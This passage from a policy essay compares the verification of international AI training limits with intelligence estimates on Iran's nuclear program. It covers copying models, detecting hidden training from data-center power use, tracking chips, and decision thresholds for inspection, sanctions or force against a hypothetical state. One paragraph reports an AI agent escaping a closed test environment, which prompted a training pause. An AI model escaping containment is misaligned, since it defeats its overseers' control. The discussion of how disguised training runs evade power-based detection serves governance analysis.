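Iran had to keep its centrifuges running to get more enriched uranium, but a trained model is a file that can be copied. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Stopping a training run after the model is finished achieves little, just as Phillips worried that Iran's halt would mean little if the weapon design was already complete. "Halted" is therefore a poor headline word for an AI finding unless the finding also accounts for copies of the model.

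Inspectors discovered Iran's undeclared work partly from uranium particles at the Kalaye Electric workshop. An AI chip, by contrast, looks the same after training a banned model as before, and its owner can delete the records. Arms controllers have also had purpose-built instruments, such as a neutron detector used under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to tell missile types apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has comparable methods for AI systems.

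Inside a monitored data center the position is better than this suggests. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), researchers found that a test on power use catches most disguised training runs within a day. Their strongest method of hiding a run escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, and it needed 93 percent more compute. This is something the Iran analysts never had, a known rate of missed violations. Suppose that inspectors think it equally likely that a data center is or is not secretly training a model, and the test finds nothing after a day. If false alarms are rare, the chance of secret training falls to

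(0.5 × 1/7) / (0.5 × 1/7 + 0.5) = 1/8

The test does not help with a data center that nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as banned training needs fewer chips. Satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Veldia's 2,000 missing chips would need a fifth of that power and, starting from zero, could pass 10²⁴ operations in six days. The draft treaty deals with this by banning any group of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the same total.

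Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI has located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips at specific facilities, though it has traced 15.7 million of them to a company. Veldia's missing chips are about one in ten thousand of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could presumably do better. New chips are easier to follow than old ones, because only a few firms make them and their key components, and inspectors could track each chip from the factory.

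Iran's program belonged to its government, whereas private AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models and have commercial reasons to keep it secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that models a company uses only internally are harder to monitor than those it releases. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures took "some consideration" because they help competitors.

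In a small real example, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. Most of the questions about Iran also apply to this halt. Outsiders would want to know which models it covered, whether similar work continued in other teams, and when it ended. OpenAI may well have done what it says, but the only public account is its own.

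A breach by a company also raises the question of whether its government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations they could reasonably detect, so that failing to report counts as a sign of complicity.

**Time.** The agencies took almost four years to notice Iran's halt, and Veldia could finish its model in 12 days. Agencies would have to agree on definitions, likelihood words and a draft format before any breach, and update the finding every few days. Each judgment should also carry an expiry date. If there is a 5 percent chance each week that Veldia restarts without anyone noticing, the chance that it has done so after eight weeks is

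1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

A finding from eight weeks ago that Veldia had "very likely" not restarted would now be too strong, even if no new evidence had arrived.

### When to act on a finding

Suppose that p is the probability that a state is breaking a limit, F is the cost of acting when it is not, and M is the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when

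p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F, the harm from acting when there is no breach, to M, the harm from not acting when there is one. An unnecessary inspection wastes some time and money, while skipping a necessary one lets a banned run continue. If F = 1 and M = 4, the threshold for inspecting is 1/5, or 0.2. Bombing a data center by mistake could kill people, start a war and wreck the treaty, while not bombing when there is a breach may do fairly little extra harm, because inspections and sanctions are still available. If F = 9 and M = 1, the threshold for bombing is 9/10, or 0.9.

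Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity, beginning with a request for clarification and going on to a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters and partial penalties. The table adds force and gives each response invented costs:

| Response | F | M | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 19 | 0.05 |
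| Inspect | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Demand a temporary shutdown | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Impose sanctions | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Use force | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a 30 percent chance that Veldia is doing banned training, other governments should ask for an explanation and inspect, and should do nothing further yet. The inspection itself may then settle the matter. Suppose that inspectors would find clear proof 80 percent of the time if Veldia is doing banned training, and would wrongly think they had found it 2 percent of the time if it is not. If they report proof, the probability rises to

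(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.94

If they find nothing, it falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 0.08

One inspection moves the probability above the threshold for force or below the threshold for another inspection. Veldia might refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues say that a verifier could presume a violation when a state refuses inspection, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or a treaty could make refusal itself a breach.

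The probability used in the rule should match the purpose of the response. The analysts are almost certain that Veldia broke the limit between January and March, and a leader who wanted to attack could quote that figure. But force would be meant to stop current training, and the chance that Veldia is training now is only 30 percent. The near-certain figure would suit sanctions that punish the past breach. Evidence of a past breach is easily mixed with evidence of a present one, as when Bush used Iran's past weapons program in his speeches as his main evidence of the present danger.

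The rule's biggest weakness is that people disagree about M. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and their draft provides for disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary. Someone who shares their view might set M at 90 instead of 1. With F still at 9, the threshold for force drops to 9/99, or about 0.09, and a government could justify bombing a data center that probably hadn't breached the limit. F should then rise too, because a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state could be catastrophic. The rule can't resolve this dispute, but it makes the parties argue openly about the harm each error would cause instead of adjusting the evidence to suit the response they want.

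M also depends on whether the action would work. If Veldia has already copied its finished model to other countries, destroying the data center would achieve very little. Lowering M from 1 to 0.1 raises the threshold for force to about 0.99.

Published thresholds for using force exist in a related field. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) includes model rules for military commanders judging whether a recording is genuine, and sets the minimum for "kinetic responses in populated areas" at 0.95. Under the decision rule, that threshold implies that a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a wrongful failure to strike. Agreeing on such numbers in advance would make it harder for governments to change the standard after seeing the evidence, a change Zenko worried about in Iran's case.

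The same rule explains why Anthropic's decision in May 2025 was reasonable. "We cannot rule it out" is a very weak finding, but the threshold for acting was low because unnecessary safeguards are a small burden on a company compared with the harm of helping someone build a biological weapon. The same finding would not come close to justifying the bombing of another country's data center.

### The case for a plain yes or no

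A graded finding gives a reluctant government an excuse to dismiss it, as the Defense Intelligence Agency's low-confidence report on the 2025 strikes did. A verdict is harder to dismiss. It also gives a state tempted to cheat a clearer idea of the consequences, and a wrongly suspected state a way to clear its name. A finding of "probably compliant" would leave an innocent company under suspicion indefinitely, and it might lose customers as a result.

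Verdicts can also be faster, because nobody has to negotiate likelihood words and grades. That matters if a banned run takes a week.

Another argument, particular to AI, is confidentiality. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests should reveal as little as possible, ideally only a yes or no, because more detail might leak a company's models or data. Companies and governments would be much more willing to accept such tests. A yes-or-no test can still support a graded finding if the inspectors publish how often it is wrong.

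A yes-or-no finding works best when the question is narrow and the evidence is documented, as with the IAEA Board's 2005 finding on Iran's reporting failures. It would suit questions such as whether a company submitted a required report or admitted inspectors on the agreed day. Whether a country has a hidden data center is a much broader question, and an official "no" would repeat the worst misreading of the 2007 estimate.

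Separate verdicts can also hide a pattern. Suppose that over two years inspectors investigate ten suspicious episodes in Veldia, and each has a 19 percent chance of being a real breach. Under a yes-or-no system, each ends with a finding of "no violation". If the episodes are independent, the chance that at least one was real is

1 − 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

Baker and colleagues anticipate this tactic and suggest partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, to deter it. Either would require a record of how likely it was that each suspected breach had occurred.

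A graded judgment and a yes-or-no verdict can work together if different people make them. Analysts would publish the graded judgment, as they did on Iran. A council of governments would then vote yes or no on a particular response, using a threshold it had agreed on beforehand. The vote would give a clear verdict, and the judgment behind it would remain public.

This arrangement would be weakest in the most important cases. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes the United States and China the first members of the governing council, so the council would probably deadlock if analysts accused either country of a breach. Other governments would then have only the graded finding to rely on, as they did with Iran in December 2007.
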